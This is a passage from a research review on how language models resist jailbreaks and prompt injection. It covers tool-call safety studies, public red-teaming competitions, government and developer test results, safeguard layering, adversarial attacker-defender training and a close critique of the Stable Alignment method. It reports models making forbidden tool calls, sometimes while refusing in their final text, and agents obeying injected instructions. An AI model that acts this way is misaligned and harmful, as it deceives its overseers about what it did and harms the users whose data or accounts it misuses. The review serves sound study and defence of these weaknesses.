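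In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models said with what they did in the same run. They collected 17,420 runs from six models by leading developers and used fixed rules to identify forbidden tool calls. With neutral standing instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of the runs with harmful requests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call and then refused in its final text in 21% of its runs. Adding an instruction to check that each action was authorised helped all six models, raising the rate of safe runs from 80% to 95% for Claude and from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2.

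Claude's lead came mostly from using tools less often. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% were safe, depending on the model. These figures are low partly because of the scoring, which in most subject areas counted any call to a tool that reads sensitive data as forbidden. But the rules did not flag all tool use, since their false-alarm rate on legitimate tasks was 3.8%. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues, in which a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks under rewritten prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. A refusal rate measured in chat is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave with tools.

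### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Older research measures accuracy on ordinary tasks, where the danger is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one. BOSS, a collection of tests that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, covers five tasks, including telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones and detecting toxic comments. Each task has one large dataset to represent familiar data and three others that differ from it, as described in the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025). Accuracy on the unfamiliar data tended to rise with accuracy on the familiar data, according to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024). If so, some of the apparent robustness in these tests is general competence.

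*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* reports tests of the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT and concludes that large models had advanced but still had room for improvement on both adversarial and unfamiliar inputs. The tests used nine datasets covering translation and four kinds of language-understanding task, according to *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023).

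*aiXamine* tests newer models on 9,592 sentences labelled positive or negative and restyled in various ways, such as by changing "do" to "doth". The 20 models with the best overall results scored between 82 and 92 out of 100 on this test, but their scores for resisting jailbreaks ranged from 47 to 99.5. Models that handled the restyled sentences well did not always resist jailbreaks. Llama 3.3 70B scored 88.6 on the restyled sentences and 47.8 on jailbreaks, whereas Qwen3.5 27B scored 86.5 and 99.5.

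The sentences may not be very unfamiliar either, since a model's pretraining data probably include a lot of Shakespeare. Yang and colleagues faced the same difficulty, and say they assume their test data are out of distribution for the models.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Size alone does not reliably protect language models from attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested two families of open models: Pythia, from 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights, and Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tests used classification tasks and models without safety training, and an attack succeeded if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. On film reviews, an optimised-text attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a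 model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The pattern was clearer for harmful requests, where larger Qwen models were steadily more robust. These models had gone through safety training, and GPT-4o was the judge. Howe and colleagues think larger models were more robust because they learn more from each safety example. When the researchers trained classifiers against attacks, the larger ones did need fewer examples, though more computation. Doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation still favoured the attacker at every size they tried, but by less for larger models.

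Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion weights, but large differences between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. The results in *aiXamine* fall in between. Qwen3.5's overall score rose from 59.0 to 73.4 between 0.8 and 4 billion weights, but only three more points between 4 and 27 billion. That score averages nine kinds of test, including privacy and the security of computer code, so it is only loosely related to resisting attacks.

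Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning reduced the success rate of a variety of attacks, in many cases towards zero, although they had not trained the models against those attacks. They also report important exceptions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the past-tense rewordings succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview and 84% to o1-mini despite the models' reasoning, but they did not vary the amount of reasoning, so more of it might have helped.

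*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) adds that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust and the attack resembles its training data. If so, reasoning makes good safety training more effective but cannot replace it. The FAR.AI results are consistent with this, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had dozens or hundreds of universal jailbreaks even at their highest reasoning settings.

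### From a weakness to its cause

One harmful response, if judged correctly, is enough to show that a model has a weakness. It is much harder to find out which part of training caused the weakness, because a finished model results from many decisions that outsiders cannot see or reverse. In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 was far more open to persuasion than Fable 5, but the tests could not show what Anthropic had changed between the two.

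Developers often add guardrails to commercial models, so a test may measure the guardrails rather than the model's training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the guardrails on the o1 models blocked 78% of the harmful requests in the present tense and 27% of those in the past tense. Someone who saw only the final results could easily credit the models with refusals that came from the guardrails.

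Comparing models that share a base narrows the possible explanations for their differences. In *aiXamine*, distillation from DeepSeek R1 cut one base model's score on subtly altered language tasks from 56.9 to 2.6, while another distillation method did much less damage. The paper attributes this to the lack of a corrective step that trains the student model on its own outputs, but the two methods also differed in other ways. A score of 2.6 is far worse than guessing would score on tasks with two or three possible answers, so the distilled model may often have answered in a form that the scoring program could not use.

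Gupta and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five open models and found that a pattern associated with refusal was weaker in four of them when tools were available. Restoring the pattern prevented some unsafe tool calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. This helps explain how the refusals fail, but not what training made them so dependent on the setting.

The failures in this section are therefore equally compatible with Liu and colleagues' view that models suffer from learning in isolation and with simple gaps in the training examples. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the training and test the same model before and after, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training it on 394 past-tense requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, removed the weakness without any social interaction.

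## What human testers and developers report about deployed models

Programs produced most of the attacks described so far, but people also attack AI systems by hand, often for pay, so that developers can fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. This is called red-teaming. Red-teamers often test a system as customers use it, with every protection switched on, which makes their results realistic but hard to trace back to the model's training.

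### Public competitions

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed to make AI agents break their rules. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest. Its sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports the results, describes it as the largest public red-teaming competition up to that time.

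The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers, and participants did not know which model they were facing. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and rules, and participants tried to provoke a given violation, such as opening another patient's medical records. They could write to the agent directly or use prompt injection, and they got immediate feedback on each attack. An AI judge ruled on the attacks first, and human experts heard appeals. Prizes totaled $171,800.

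Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 62,000, or roughly one in 29, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on all the target behaviours. Counted by session, the attack success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for prompt injection. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, with rates of 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for prompt injection. This was not a controlled comparison, because participants chose their own methods, but the gap is large enough that a model's resistance to attacks by its own user is probably a poor guide to its resistance to instructions in the material it reads.

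The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark, called ART, and ran them on 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. On most models, ten attempts produced violations for nearly all of the behaviours. These rates overstate the everyday risk, since each attack had already worked on some model.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on less robust ones too, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. Capability was a poor predictor of robustness. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini, whereas OpenAI's researchers had reported more encouraging results for o1.

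Anthropic stopped reporting results on the ART benchmark because its Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. Only a few generations earlier, Gray Swan's strongest attacks still succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

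Gray Swan has since held further competitions, including rounds in the first and second quarters of 2026. They focus on prompt injections that would cause irreversible harm, such as deleting data or making an unintended payment. AISI, its US counterpart and several developers helped build a new benchmark from the attacks, and Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on versions of it.

### Expert time as a measure

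AISI has tested leading AI systems since November 2023 and released its first public analysis of the trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It defines these as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests, which is looser than the 75% threshold FAR.AI used in its leaderboard.

The time its experts needed has nonetheless increased for certain models and kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that it rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that protection still varies between companies.

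When every system eventually fails, the time to failure is more useful than a yes-or-no result because it measures how much work an attack takes. AISI's testers presumably improved with practice, which should have shortened their times, so the increase probably understates how much harder the systems became to break. But once one person has spent several hours finding a universal jailbreak, they can publish it, and others can then use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

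AISI also works with developers to strengthen the safeguards it tests. Some of the improvement may come from developers fixing weaknesses that AISI's experts found, and some from classifiers that act as guardrails around the model. The times alone cannot show how much came from better safety training.

### Figures from the newest system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published at the model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model performed about as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

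The Opus 5 card gives the baseline for Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competition against its own models without additional safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards.

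OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, reports a test that Gray Swan ran with 1,810 attacks from the first two rounds of 2026. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test description states that Astra had its safeguards enabled but not whether Sol did. If Sol ran without them, part of the improvement is due to the safeguards.

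Sol appears in both of these cards, at 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so the two tests were not equally hard. The larger set of attacks may account for the difference, or the safeguards may have differed. The two cards are therefore not enough to conclude that Astra is four times as vulnerable as Opus 5.

OpenAI's internal tests use automated attackers. Astra failed to resist 0.21% of prompt injection attacks, down from 3.77%. OpenAI tested jailbreaks with its production safeguards switched off, using both a fixed list of prompts and adaptive attackers that could continue over several turns. The adaptive test counted a defence as successful only if the model resisted every attempt. Astra did better than its predecessors on both jailbreak tests.

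OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI notes that it built the fixed list in the system card from prompts designed to break earlier models, so those models would be expected to score low. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests, so its gains are unlikely to come simply from refusing more.

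Anthropic's account of jailbreaks of Opus 5.5 mainly covers the safeguards around the model. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, and says the safeguards against cyber misuse are about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1. It has temporarily set these cyber safeguards to block more than necessary while it works on the false alarms.

Opus 5.5 is less strict without its extra production safeguards. In a test of coding agents that lacked them, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work at the highest. A developer with good classifiers can accept the lower refusal rate in exchange for a more helpful model. Earlier models show a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 refused 89.0% of malicious requests and completed 99.8% of legitimate ones, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% and completed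 91.6%.

### A robust model and a robust system

A deployed system consists of a model and whatever the developer places around it. Some classifiers check the model's inputs, and others check its answers or proposed actions. Developers also monitor accounts for signs of misuse. OpenAI lists three layers for its recent models: refusals learned in training, classifiers, and detection after the fact. It treats accounts it considers higher-risk more conservatively, so two people who send Astra the same prompt may get different responses.

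Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. A tester who sends Opus 5.5 such a task may therefore be measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public and has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while only approved people and organisations can use Mythos directly. If an attack works on Mythos 5.1 but fails on Fable 5.1, the difference cannot come from how Anthropic trained the model.

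In Franco's tests, Fable 5.1 returned a response more often than Fable 5 did. Anthropic had adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to give fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. That may explain some of the extra responses, though Franco did not test it.

A little arithmetic shows why a system's figure reveals so little about its model. Let a be the attack success rate on the bare model, and m the share of those successful attacks that the safeguards miss. Then

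attack success rate on the system = a × m

If a model fails on 20% of attacks and its safeguards miss 5% of those failures, 1% of attacks succeed against the whole system. The rate is also 1% if the model fails on only 2% of attacks and its safeguards miss half of those failures. The second model is ten times as robust, but someone testing from the outside would see the same rate for both systems.

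Anthropic tested models as web-browsing agents, first without safeguards and then in "auto mode", which uses classifiers to check incoming text and another to block dangerous actions. Professional red-teamers supplied the prompt injections for 129 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each. The table gives Anthropic's published results with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode |
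|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Without safeguards, attacks succeeded about 32 times as often on Mythos 5 as on Sonnet 5. In auto mode, no attacks succeeded on either model, and those results alone could wrongly suggest that their training was equally effective. Even with no successes in 129 environments, the true share of such environments in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts could still be around 2%.

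Safeguards don't stop the same share of attacks on every model, so a model's success rate without them can't be calculated from its rate with them. In a test of coding agents, an adaptive attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Classifiers on incoming text cut the attacker's success rate by about two-thirds for two models, from 7.03% to 2.09% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5. For Mythos 5, the rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from eight to 11, though that rise may be chance.

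Opus 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8 in both tests. The safeguards were switched off, so the improvement came from the model itself. But as with Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the figures cannot show which change in training produced it.

### What OpenAI discloses about multi-agent training

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes safety training in which an attacker model, also called GPT-Red, learned by reinforcement learning against a varied group of defender models. The attacker earned rewards for causing genuine failures, such as successful prompt injections. The defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still completing the original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI calls this self-play, although the attacker and defenders were separate models.

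After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used it to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from an attacker trained in that multi-agent contest without taking part itself, and the attacker was no longer learning from its opponents. OpenAI says it continued the approach with Astra.

In OpenAI's replica of an earlier public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This is a reason not to treat human testers' failure to break a model as proof that it is safe, at least where an attacker can automate the search.

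The evidence that GPT-Red made the released models more robust is promising but indirect. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, in which users try to override an application's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. OpenAI also reports that ordinary abilities were unaffected and that the model did not resist attacks merely by refusing legitimate requests. But the announcement compares successive releases, which may have differed in other ways. Sol's lowest published failure rate, 0.05%, is for direct injections written by GPT-Red, whose attacks it had trained on. In Anthropic's test, which used attacks devised by people, a single indirect injection succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time. Because the two tests used different kinds of injection, Sol's familiarity with GPT-Red's attacks explains at most part of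 that gap.

Progress against prompt injection may not extend to jailbreaks. OpenAI says it used forerunners of GPT-Red in every production model since GPT-5.3 and that each release became more robust. But the blogger thezvi, reviewing GPT-5.5's system card in *GPT 5.5*, noted that the model was slightly less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

GPT-Red's training is social only in that models respond to one another as opponents. OpenAI's description does not include a simulated society like the one in Stable Alignment. OpenAI says Astra's wider values training uses a large and varied set of examples of how its principles apply in real situations. These examples could supply the variety in Liu and colleagues' proposal without any interaction between agents.

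## The simulated-society experiment: Stable Alignment

To test their claim about isolation, Liu and colleagues trained a small model on the record of a simulated society, a method they call Stable Alignment. They published the work at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The models they used are now several generations old, but other researchers have built on the design. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) describes a later method that extends it to conversations of several turns.

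### A society of a hundred agents

In Liu and colleagues' simulation, Sandbox, each society has 100 agents on a 10 × 10 grid. All the agents in a society run on the same language model, but each has its own memory of the questions it has answered. The researchers ran three societies, one each on OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. They took 9,662 questions on controversial or risky subjects from Anthropic's public RLHF dataset.

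Suppose a parent asks whether to read their teenage daughter's diary. One agent receives the question and searches its memory for a similar one. If it finds a close enough match, its earlier answer is added to the prompt to keep its opinions consistent. The agent then drafts an answer, perhaps "Yes, you pay the rent." A partly random selection of the other agents sees the draft. Each gives it one rating from 1 to 7 for how well it fits shared social values and another for how much that agent would like to keep talking to the draft's author, with reasons. The first agent uses these comments to revise its answer, perhaps to "Ask her what's worrying her instead." Observer agents, which run on ChatGPT and have no memory, rate both versions. The revised answer goes into the first agent's memory and influences what it writes later.

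The rounds continue until the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings stops rising. Multiplying the two ratings discourages blank refusals, since a safe but dull answer should score poorly for engagement.

Two differences weaken the analogy with human upbringing. Liu and colleagues hoped that social norms would emerge from the discussions, but their prompt for feedback already defined a good answer as harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, so the agents worked out how to apply a standard they had been given. Liu and colleagues also kept the model they were training out of the society because a model can deteriorate when it trains on its own output. The model therefore learned from other models' mistakes and, unlike a model in RLHF, received no feedback on its own answers.

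### Three kinds of training example

The simulations produced 169,000 training examples, which Liu and colleagues used to train a model in three stages. In the imitation stage, the model is given a question with several answers and learns to make the highest-rated answer more likely and the others less likely. In the self-critic stage, it is given a question with one answer, good or bad, and learns to write feedback on that answer. In the realignment stage, it is given a question with a poor draft and learns to write feedback followed by a better answer. In the diary example, a realignment prompt would contain the parent's question and the draft "Yes, you pay the rent."

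Ecosyste.ms' *Stable Alignment*, an indexed copy of the project's code page, lists the examples by stage and by the model that ran the society, in thousands:

| Stage | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 18.2 | 10.4 | 20.2 | 48.8 |
| Self-critic | 36.3 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 94.6 |
| Realignment | 18.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 25.6 |
| Total | 72.7 | 32.1 | 64.2 | 169.0 |

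More than half of the examples teach criticism. Most of the realignment examples came from text-davinci-002, the oldest of the three models, perhaps because its drafts needed more correction.

Liu and colleagues trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Training took about ten hours on eight specialised chips. Part of their argument for the method is that it needs few computing resources. RLHF has to keep a reward model in memory alongside the language model, whereas the simulated society can generate its data before training begins.

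### Learning from the ratings

The imitation and realignment stages use a loss that Liu and colleagues call contrastive preference optimisation (CPO). Each batch contains several responses to the same prompt. The loss J on a response is low when the model finds that response likely and high when it finds it unlikely. If the top-rated response has loss J_best and rating r_best, and each other response i has loss J_i and rating r_i, the loss for the batch is

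J_best + λ × Σ max( J_best − J_i + (r_best − r_i) × M, 0 )

where the sum runs over all the responses except the best. The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best response. The second is a penalty for every other response that the model still finds too likely. M determines how far a response must fall behind the best one for each point of difference in their ratings, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

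Take three answers to the parent, with invented figures. "Ask her what's worrying her" has a rating of 7 and a loss of 1.2. "Only if you fear for her safety" has a rating of 5 and a loss of 1.5. "Yes, you pay the rent" has a rating of 2 and a loss of 1.0, the lowest of the three, so the model currently finds the worst answer the most likely. With M = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the calculation is

rating 5: max(1.2 − 1.5 + 2 × 0.1, 0) = max(−0.1, 0) = 0

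rating 2: max(1.2 − 1.0 + 5 × 0.1, 0) = 0.7

total: 1.2 + 0.2 × (0 + 0.7) = 1.34

The middling answer is already far enough behind the best one that it adds nothing to the overall loss. The worst answer keeps adding to it until its loss exceeds the best answer's by 0.5. Until then, training makes the best answer more likely with a weight of 1.2 (1 from the first term and 0.2 from the penalty) and the worst answer less likely with a weight of 0.2.

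CPO uses the size of the gap between answers' ratings, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO) measures answers against the starting model. CPO therefore pushes the model further from a terrible answer than from a mediocre one.

The code in the paper's appendix uses a slightly different version of the loss, which averages the differences before replacing negative values with zero. In the example, the average of −0.1 and 0.7 is 0.3, and the total becomes 1.26. This version can fail to penalize a bad answer. If the middling answer had a loss of 2.3, the average would be −0.1 and the penalty would be zero, even though the model still assigned a higher likelihood to the worst answer than to the best.

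Liu and colleagues used a λ of 0.2 and three lower-rated responses for each top-rated one. When they made either number much larger, alignment ratings fell and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text.

### The published scores

The main test, HH, consists of 200 questions from the same Anthropic data. Liu and colleagues made sure none had appeared in the simulation. They also created an adversarial version, HH-A, by adding a bad answer to the end of each prompt. People rated the responses from 1 (extremely misaligned) to 10 (extremely aligned).

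| Model | HH | HH-A |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 | 3.28 |
| Alpaca | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on Sandbox's good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| TRLX | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment without realignment | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

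TRLX is an open-source implementation of RLHF, and RRHF trains models on rankings of answers. Stable Alignment beat every other method that started from LLaMA 7B, by a wide margin on HH-A, and came close to ChatGPT.

People's direct comparisons agreed with the ratings. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 judgements for each pair of models. People found Stable Alignment at least as good as ChatGPT 66% of the time on the ordinary questions and 69% of the time on the adversarial ones. In a separate study, 206 Americans rated responses from 1 to 7. Stable Alignment averaged 5.52 for harmlessness, about the same as ChatGPT's 5.69, and scored significantly higher for engagement.

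Liu and colleagues also ran four tests that they consider out-of-domain, because the simulation had not covered their topics. Moral Stories asks for the moral action in a social situation, and MIC for the chatbot reply that respects moral rules of thumb. The researchers used the part of ETHICS that concerns duties. TruthfulQA asks for the truth where misinformation is common. The scores are percentages correct:

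| Model | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 46 | 38 | 41 | 28 |
| DPO | 63 | 61 | 57 | 36 |
| RRHF | 74 | 67 | 63 | 38 |
| Stable Alignment without realignment | 72 | 68 | 64 | 47 |
| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 78 | 73 | 65 | 53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 84 | 79 | 76 | 60 |

These results give some support to the claim about unfamiliar situations, though the lead over RRHF shrinks from 15 points on TruthfulQA to two on ETHICS. None of the four tests puts the model under attack. They check which of several ready-made answers the model ranks highest, so they measure whether it recognises a good answer. A model can do that and still write a harmful answer when a user presses it.

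### What the adversarial test measures

An HH-A prompt consists of a question and a bad answer to it, and so does most of a realignment prompt. In the July 2023 preprint by Liu and colleagues, the realignment instruction combines the question, a low-rated draft and a request to revise it, and the other agents' comments follow the instruction. The questions in HH-A were new to the model, but it had trained on thousands of prompts with almost the same structure.

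The researchers themselves report that realignment examples help against jailbreaks because jailbreaks often put bad behaviour into the prompt. The examples are a reasonable defence against that kind of attack, just as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense examples were against another. But the result is much weaker evidence about attacks that look different, such as role-play, encodings or persuasion, none of which HH-A includes.

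The scores by stage fit this explanation. The full method scores 1.96 points higher on HH-A than imitation alone, and the realignment stage accounts for 1.64 of those points. However, the same stage also raised the ordinary HH score from 6.56 to 7.35 and improved the results on all four out-of-domain tests, where the prompts contain no bad draft to correct. If those gains are real, the model learned something more general than how to handle one format.

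But the July preprint suggests the opposite. Leaving out the realignment examples lowered the adversarial score from 7.87 to 6.03, but the ordinary score only from 7.73 to 7.65. One would expect this if the examples had mainly prepared the model for prompts that contain a bad draft. GPT-4 judged the responses in the preprint and people judged them in the conference version, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

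Another odd result is that the full model scored 0.88 points higher under attack than without it. ChatGPT gained 0.71 points. The bad answer may show a well-trained model what to avoid, but it can lead a weaker one to answer badly too, as Alpaca's fall from 5.49 to 2.52 shows.

The appendix gives results for other base models, including two sizes of Google's PaLM 2:

| Base model | HH before | HH-A before | HH after | HH-A after |
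|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4.34 | 3.28 | 7.30 | 8.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.59 | 3.59 | 7.38 | 8.29 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 6.21 | 4.34 | 7.49 | 8.39 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 7.33 | 8.31 | 7.55 | 8.44 |

Liu and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the method works on many models, and for three of the four the improvement is very large. Unicorn, however, scored 8.31 on HH-A without any Sandbox training, higher than the paper's main model. After training, all four models scored between 8.25 and 8.44, although they had started as much as five points apart. HH-A probably shows whether a model follows the bad answer in front of it, but it seems too easy a test for ranking models that have learned not to.

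An average rating also doesn't show how often a model fails badly. The paper's results list a figure of 1.4 alongside the score of 8.23. If that is the standard deviation of the ratings, up to 10% of them could be 4 or lower (by Cantelli's inequality). The real share may be much smaller, but neither it nor an attack success rate can be calculated from the published figures. HH-A is also a static test.

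The closest examples to an ordinary jailbreak in the appendix are three differently worded questions about robbing a bank, one of which claims a charitable purpose. The model refused all three, beginning each reply with "I'm sorry, but I cannot". One refusal also included "As an AI language model", part of the stock refusal that Liu and colleagues had criticised. Qi and colleagues found that safety training often changes little beyond such openings. These samples provide no evidence that Stable Alignment changed more than the openings, but three examples are too few to show that it didn't.

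None of the six benchmarks measures over-refusal directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model sometimes gives generic answers, and they suggest training on longer dialogues so that a model can find out what a user wants before rejecting a request that only looks dangerous. The other limits they list are that the interactions are all text, the tests are mainly in English, the simulation treats social norms as fixed, and agents built on public models may mostly reflect mainstream opinion.

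### The society, the method and the teachers

Liu and colleagues made the Sandbox data available to every training method they compared, so their main comparison shows which method used the data best, not whether social data works better than another kind. LLaMA and Alpaca had no Sandbox data, but they had no other safety training in its place, so including them doesn't test social data against an alternative either.

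The record was not enough by itself, since Alpaca fine-tuned on the society's good answers scored only 3.49 on HH-A. Methods that also learned from worse answers did much better, but CPO had little advantage among them, scoring 6.27 with the imitation stage alone against 6.24 for RRHF. Stable Alignment gained a larger lead only when the model also learned to criticise and revise. Liu and colleagues do not specify whether the DPO, RRHF and TRLX models were also trained on realignment prompts. If they weren't, those models had no training on the HH-A format before the test.

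Distillation is another possible explanation. The models in the societies were far larger than the 7-billion-weight model that learned from them. One of the three societies ran on GPT-4, and ChatGPT rated the answers. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on large models' outputs made small models significantly safer without giving them the large models' knowledge or reasoning. They say their own results seem consistent with it.

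The researchers tested one version of this explanation, that the student simply inherited the effects of its teachers' RLHF. They ran Sandbox using only models that had never trained against a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. If the explanation were right, the student should have done worse, but it scored 8.22 on HH-A, practically the same as the 8.21 reported for the default version in that comparison. This is good evidence that the agents did not need RLHF. It does not rule out distillation in general, because text-davinci-002 still had 25 times as many weights as the student, and the observers that supplied the ratings normally ran on ChatGPT, which had gone through RLHF.

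The most direct evidence on whether a society helps comes from a variant with a single agent, which had no peers to comment on its drafts. Liu and colleagues trained student models on its output and tested them on HH and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to elicit offensive text. Higher scores are better on both.

| Base model and training | HH | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (LLaMA 7B) | 5.49 | 10.6 |
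| + single agent | 7.22 | 11.5 |
| + full society | 7.35 | 13.7 |
| Llama 2 7B with Alpaca's training | 5.73 | 10.9 |
| + single agent | 7.26 | 12.2 |
| + full society | 7.42 | 14.2 |

On HH, the single agent produced over 90% of the improvement. The remaining gap of 0.13 points for LLaMA could easily be chance, since the margin of error on such a difference would be about 0.3 points if the spread the paper reports is the standard deviation over 200 questions. On the toxicity test, however, the single agent produced only 29% of the improvement for LLaMA and 39% for Llama 2, and the society supplied the rest. This is the best evidence in the paper that interaction between agents had an effect beyond what a single agent provides. Liu and colleagues think the single agent did worse because it had no opportunity to improve during the simulation.

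Even so, the comparison leaves some doubt, because Liu and colleagues don't specify which model played the single agent or whether the two sets of training data were the same size. If the agent ran on a weaker model than GPT-4 or produced fewer examples, the society's advantage may have little to do with conversation. The paper also gives no HH-A score for the single-agent version, so the comparison's relevance to jailbreaks is unknown.

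Liu and colleagues also report that the student learned faster and ended up better aligned with data from the full society than with "vanilla distillation" from agents without memories. They measured this by the score that TRLX's reward model gave to the student's answers, not by HH-A. Given the paper's own argument against reward models, a higher score is limited evidence of better behaviour, and it is no evidence of resistance to attack. The preprint seems to describe the same comparison differently, as one with good and bad answers but no step-by-step revisions. If so, either the memory or the revisions could have made the difference.

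Stable Alignment did not make the models less capable. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Alpaca's score rose from 33.7% to 34.2%, and the Llama 2 version's from 42.6% to 43.3%.

### Revisions and later tests

The paper changed a good deal between versions. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) posted the first on 26 May, the second in July, and the third, retitled *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, on 28 October.

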